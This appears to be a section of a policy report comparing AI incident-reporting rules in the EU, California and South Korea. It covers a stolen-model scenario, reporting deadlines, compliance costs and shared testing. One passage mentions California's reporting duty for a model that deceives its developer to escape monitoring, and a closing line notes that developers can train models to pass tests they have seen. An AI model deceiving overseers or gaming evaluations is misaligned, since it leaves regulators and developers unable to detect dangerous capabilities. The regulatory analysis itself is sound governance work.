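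Conflicting rules are the most serious kind of divergence, because a company cannot obey them all. There seems to be no documented case of two AI safety rules conflicting, though the American order of June 2026 came close to creating one. If it had still applied in full that September, the European Commission could have demanded access to Mythos for an evaluation, and Anthropic would have needed an American licence to comply.

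The exceptions for confidential information could also cause a conflict. Under the Code, a company may redact an incident report only where other EU law requires it. SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect American national security or to comply with federal or state law. The Code has no exception for a case where American officials order a company to keep secret how a foreign state stole its model. Because the Code is voluntary, a company that obeyed such an order would be breaking a commitment rather than a statute.

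The nearest real conflict between national rules concerned privacy. In May 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, although the GDPR gives Europeans a right to deletion. OpenAI objected, and the obligation ended that September.

### Reporting a stolen model

Suppose thieves copy the parameters of a frontier model. The developer is American, has signed the Code, and sells the model in Europe and South Korea. It discovers the theft, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has been hurt.

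The table shows what the developer would have to report. The European column follows the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), and the Californian one follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Korea's law leaves the details of its safety duties for the largest systems to a ministerial notice. That notice was still a draft in August 2026, when the software industry association BSA described its terms in a submission to the science ministry, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026).

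| | EU, for signatories of the Code | California | South Korea, draft notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of parameters | Theft of parameters that "results in death or bodily injury" | An AI failure or similar event that causes a risk to life, bodily safety or basic rights to materialise, or seriously harms public safety |
| First report | Within 5 days of learning that the model was involved | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours of learning of the incident |
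| Later reports | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that | Optional amendments | First response within 7 days of the first report, and the outcome within 15 |
| Recipient | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Science ministry |
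| Content | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, and advice to the authorities; later, the root cause and any related patterns | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | In the outcome report: cause, scale of damage, removal of remaining risks, and a plan to prevent a repeat |

Under these rules, only the EU clearly requires the developer to report the theft. California requires no report until somebody is hurt. In Korea, the duty to report depends on whether a theft counts as an AI failure or similar event, and on whether a risk can have "materialised" before the thieves use the model. The EU's Code goes further than the AI Act, which defines a serious incident by its harm. A company that had not signed the Code could therefore argue that the theft was not a serious incident, though the AI Office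 could reply that losing a frontier model is serious harm to property.

The first problem is a gap in reporting rather than too many forms. California's emergency office might never learn that a frontier model had been stolen from a Californian company unless the company chose to report it.

Suppose that a month later the thieves use the model to attack hospitals in Germany, California and Korea, and a patient dies in each. All three regimes then apply. Korea's reports are due on about days 1, 8 and 16 after the company learns of the attacks. The EU's first report is due on day 2 if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and on day 10 if only the deaths trigger it. California's report is due on day 15, with an earlier warning if more patients are in immediate danger. If the company files its first EU report on day 2 and resolves the incident on day 40, it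 must also send the AI Office an update by day 30 and a final report by day 100. In that case the company files seven reports in total, or eight with California's early warning.

A company could use most of the same content in its incident reports to the EU, California and Korea. The EU's first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, which is nearly everything California requires. For California, the company would have to add why the incident meets the state's definition and whether it involved internal use. For Korea, it would need a translation and, by day 16, an account of the cause, which the EU lets companies leave for a later report. Korea's deadline would apply even if the company had not yet found the cause.

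The reporting burden is small overall but badly timed. As an invented example, suppose ten people spend five weeks on the investigation, or 2,000 hours, and each of the seven reports takes 25 hours. The reports add about 9% to the work. But two of them have to be written in the first two days, when the ten people might work 240 hours in total, and those two take 50 hours, equal to about a fifth of that time. Lawyers can do much of the writing, but engineers still have to supply the facts while they are trying to contain the attack.

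BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, makes this objection to Korea's deadlines. It wants more time for the first report, in line with the EU and California, and no fixed deadline for the final one. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a September 2025 draft set the reporting deadline at seven days after a serious incident, so the ministry has since moved further from the EU and California.

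BSA also asks Korea to define an incident by concrete harm, such as death, serious injury or major property damage. This would bring the Korean definition closer to the American one and save paperwork. But it would also make people less safe, because the developer would probably not have to report the theft. A warning is most useful at that point, while hospitals still have a month to patch their systems.

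### What each definition misses

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for this kind of blind spot. They designed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applied them to ten incidents. Under the criteria, five needed a coordinated response, two needed an alert, and three needed neither. They then used what they learned to criticise the EU's and California's definitions. They did not test the ten incidents against each law, and they made the judgments themselves, so their results are better evidence that the definitions have gaps than of how often incidents fall into those gaps.

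The EU and California differ widely in the harms they cover. The EU's categories are death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53 ties most of its reporting to death, bodily injury or a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Gomez and colleagues quote a version that also counts theft of model parameters leading to property damage. That wording comes from SB 53's whistleblower protections, and the reporting duty omits property damage from its parameter-theft category.

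Each law therefore requires reports of some incidents that the other misses. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which falls far below California's thresholds. A signatory of the Code would have to report it if the harm was serious, because the Code counts harm to mental health. California requires a report when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The AI Act's definition has no equivalent. Here the fourth premise looks wrong, because a second law adds warnings that the first would not produce.

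But both laws share some gaps that a third law on the same pattern would not close. Neither law requires many small harms with a common cause to be assessed together. At the peak of the Grok scandal, users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, yet no single image would have been rated severe if each had been assessed separately. EU financial regulation already requires banks to combine related computer failures in this way.

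A rule that requires confirmed harm also depends on information developers may not have. The developer in the example can see that someone has stolen its model, but it may never learn that the stolen copy was used against a hospital in Korea, and the hospital that was harmed doesn't know about the theft.

### What compliance costs, and who pays

The third premise is that developers would otherwise spend the resources on safety. A company with revenue of $500 million, SB 53's threshold for a large frontier developer, could employ ten compliance staff at $300,000 each for 0.6% of that. If the rules disappeared, nothing would oblige it to spend the $3 million on safety research instead of computing power or dividends. The premise is more convincing for the few engineers who understand a particular model, because a company cannot quickly hire more of them in an emergency.

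Published estimates of what AI rules cost are mostly forecasts. Fritz and Giardini say that divergence hurts small firms most. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) says the same, but neither gives figures. Measurements from other fields partly support them. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic used staffing data from American employers for 2002 to 2014 and found that regulatory compliance took up an average of 1.34% of the wage bill. The share peaked at workplaces with around 500 employees and was lower at smaller and larger ones.

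In a 2022 working paper, Chen, Frey and Presidente estimated that the GDPR cut profits by 8% at the companies exposed to it. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected, while small ones lost almost twice the average. The 8% includes lost business as well as compliance work. The paper does not measure the cost of divergence, which is the extra cost of a second country's law to a company that already complies with the first.

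Size thresholds in frontier safety rules shift the burden towards companies that can bear it. SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue. Developers with less revenue must still report incidents, but few small companies could afford to train such a model. The EU's lower compute threshold can cover mid-sized developers, though the Code allows simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms.

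The burden may be greater for smaller firms that modify other companies' models. Under Korea's draft, a company takes on the full set of safety duties if it substantially changes a model and thereby brings it within the rules. BSA objects that such a company cannot assess risks from training it never saw. The objection is reasonable, but the problem will seldom arise because fine-tuning usually adds little to the computation used to train the original model.

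### The case for divergence

Some people welcome or at least accept divergence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* calls it a new reality rather than a failure, although the article is mostly about how businesses adopt AI.

One argument for divergent rules is that regulators can learn from one another's experiments. So far, though, governments have mostly copied texts before anyone could see how they worked. New York, for example, dropped its own draft definition, which had required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and took California's. Better evidence may come from California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents, which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. But the state must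 anonymise and combine the reports, so other regulators may learn how many incidents there were without learning much about why they happened.

Several evaluators may also catch more errors than one. Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability in a model. If three evaluators make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or about 3%. But suppose 20 of those 30 percentage points come from abilities that no current test can detect. Each evaluator then misses one in eight of the detectable abilities, and the chance that all three miss a dangerous ability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20%. The benefit depends on how different the evaluators' methods are, so three regulators who use the same test gain almost nothing.

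More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, three independent reviewers will produce at least one false alarm for about 14% of safe models. That is tolerable if a flag leads to further questions, but much less so if any one reviewer can stop a launch.

The third argument concerns capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. If several regulators have power over a company, the others can still scrutinize it after one is captured. If Congress overrode California's law, for example, signatories would still have to report a stolen model to the AI Office. The remaining scrutiny protects people elsewhere only if the regulator can get the company to change the model itself or can share what it learns.

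### Common standards

The easiest remedy is a common format for reports. The OECD has published a reporting framework that it intends as a global benchmark, and Sidhu and colleagues propose their own template. They say that differing definitions cause real friction because definitions determine a company's obligations, but that variety in systems for classifying incidents can be useful because each helps answer a different question.

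Governments could agree on the fields of the reporting form without adopting a single definition of what triggers a report. The OECD's definition covers harm that has occurred but not near misses, so using it as a common trigger could leave out the stolen model. In the hospital example, the company would fill in one core report and attach a short page for each regulator. It would probably have to send the copies itself, because SB 53's list of bodies to which officials may forward a report includes state and federal bodies but no foreign regulators.

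Auditors can also certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows how a company could use a single set of controls and evidence for that standard, the American government's voluntary risk framework and the AI Act. The scheme is conceptual and has had no long-term trial in real companies. Dhiman also stresses that a voluntary certificate cannot replace legal compliance. ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's processes, so a company could hold the certificate even if nobody had checked whether its model could help design a pathogen.

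### Mutual recognition and shared testing

Under mutual recognition, one regulator accepts another's checks in place of its own. Since 2019, the EU and the United States have relied on each other's inspections of factories that make human medicines. No such agreement appears to exist for evaluations of frontier models. Völkerrechtsblog proposes one modelled on the EU's decisions that a foreign country protects personal data adequately. An agreement of this kind could be fragile, because the EU's top court has twice struck down such a decision for the United States, and companies then had to find another legal basis for transferring data there.

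SB 53 already lets California designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and developers can then comply by following that rule. Foreign rules don't qualify. A similar clause for the Code's breach reports would be simple to write and would give California earlier warning of thefts.

Recognising evaluations is harder. Only the EU firmly requires developers to evaluate their models, so other countries have little for it to recognise in return. Recognition also removes a second evaluation that might catch what the first missed. If the EU approved a model after a weak test for cyberattack skills and Japan accepted the result, both would miss the same danger. Countries with their own evaluators, such as Britain and Japan, would therefore lose a safety check by accepting foreign results, while a country with no evaluators would lose nothing.

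Shared testing keeps more of that check. In November 2024, ten members, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan, Korea and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. American, British and Singaporean institutes began with a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1, and later exercises covered several languages and AI agents. These tests were meant mainly to compare methods, not to decide whether a model was safe to sell. The network cannot make a company hand over a model, so it depends on its members' own access.

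Even so, the network could influence regulation through the Code. When signatories identify a model's risks, they must take account of any risk information from the network that the AI Office has endorsed for that purpose. The institutes could use this to circulate a core set of tests that every member accepts, so that companies don't have to repeat them. Each institute should also keep some unpublished tests of its own, because developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen.
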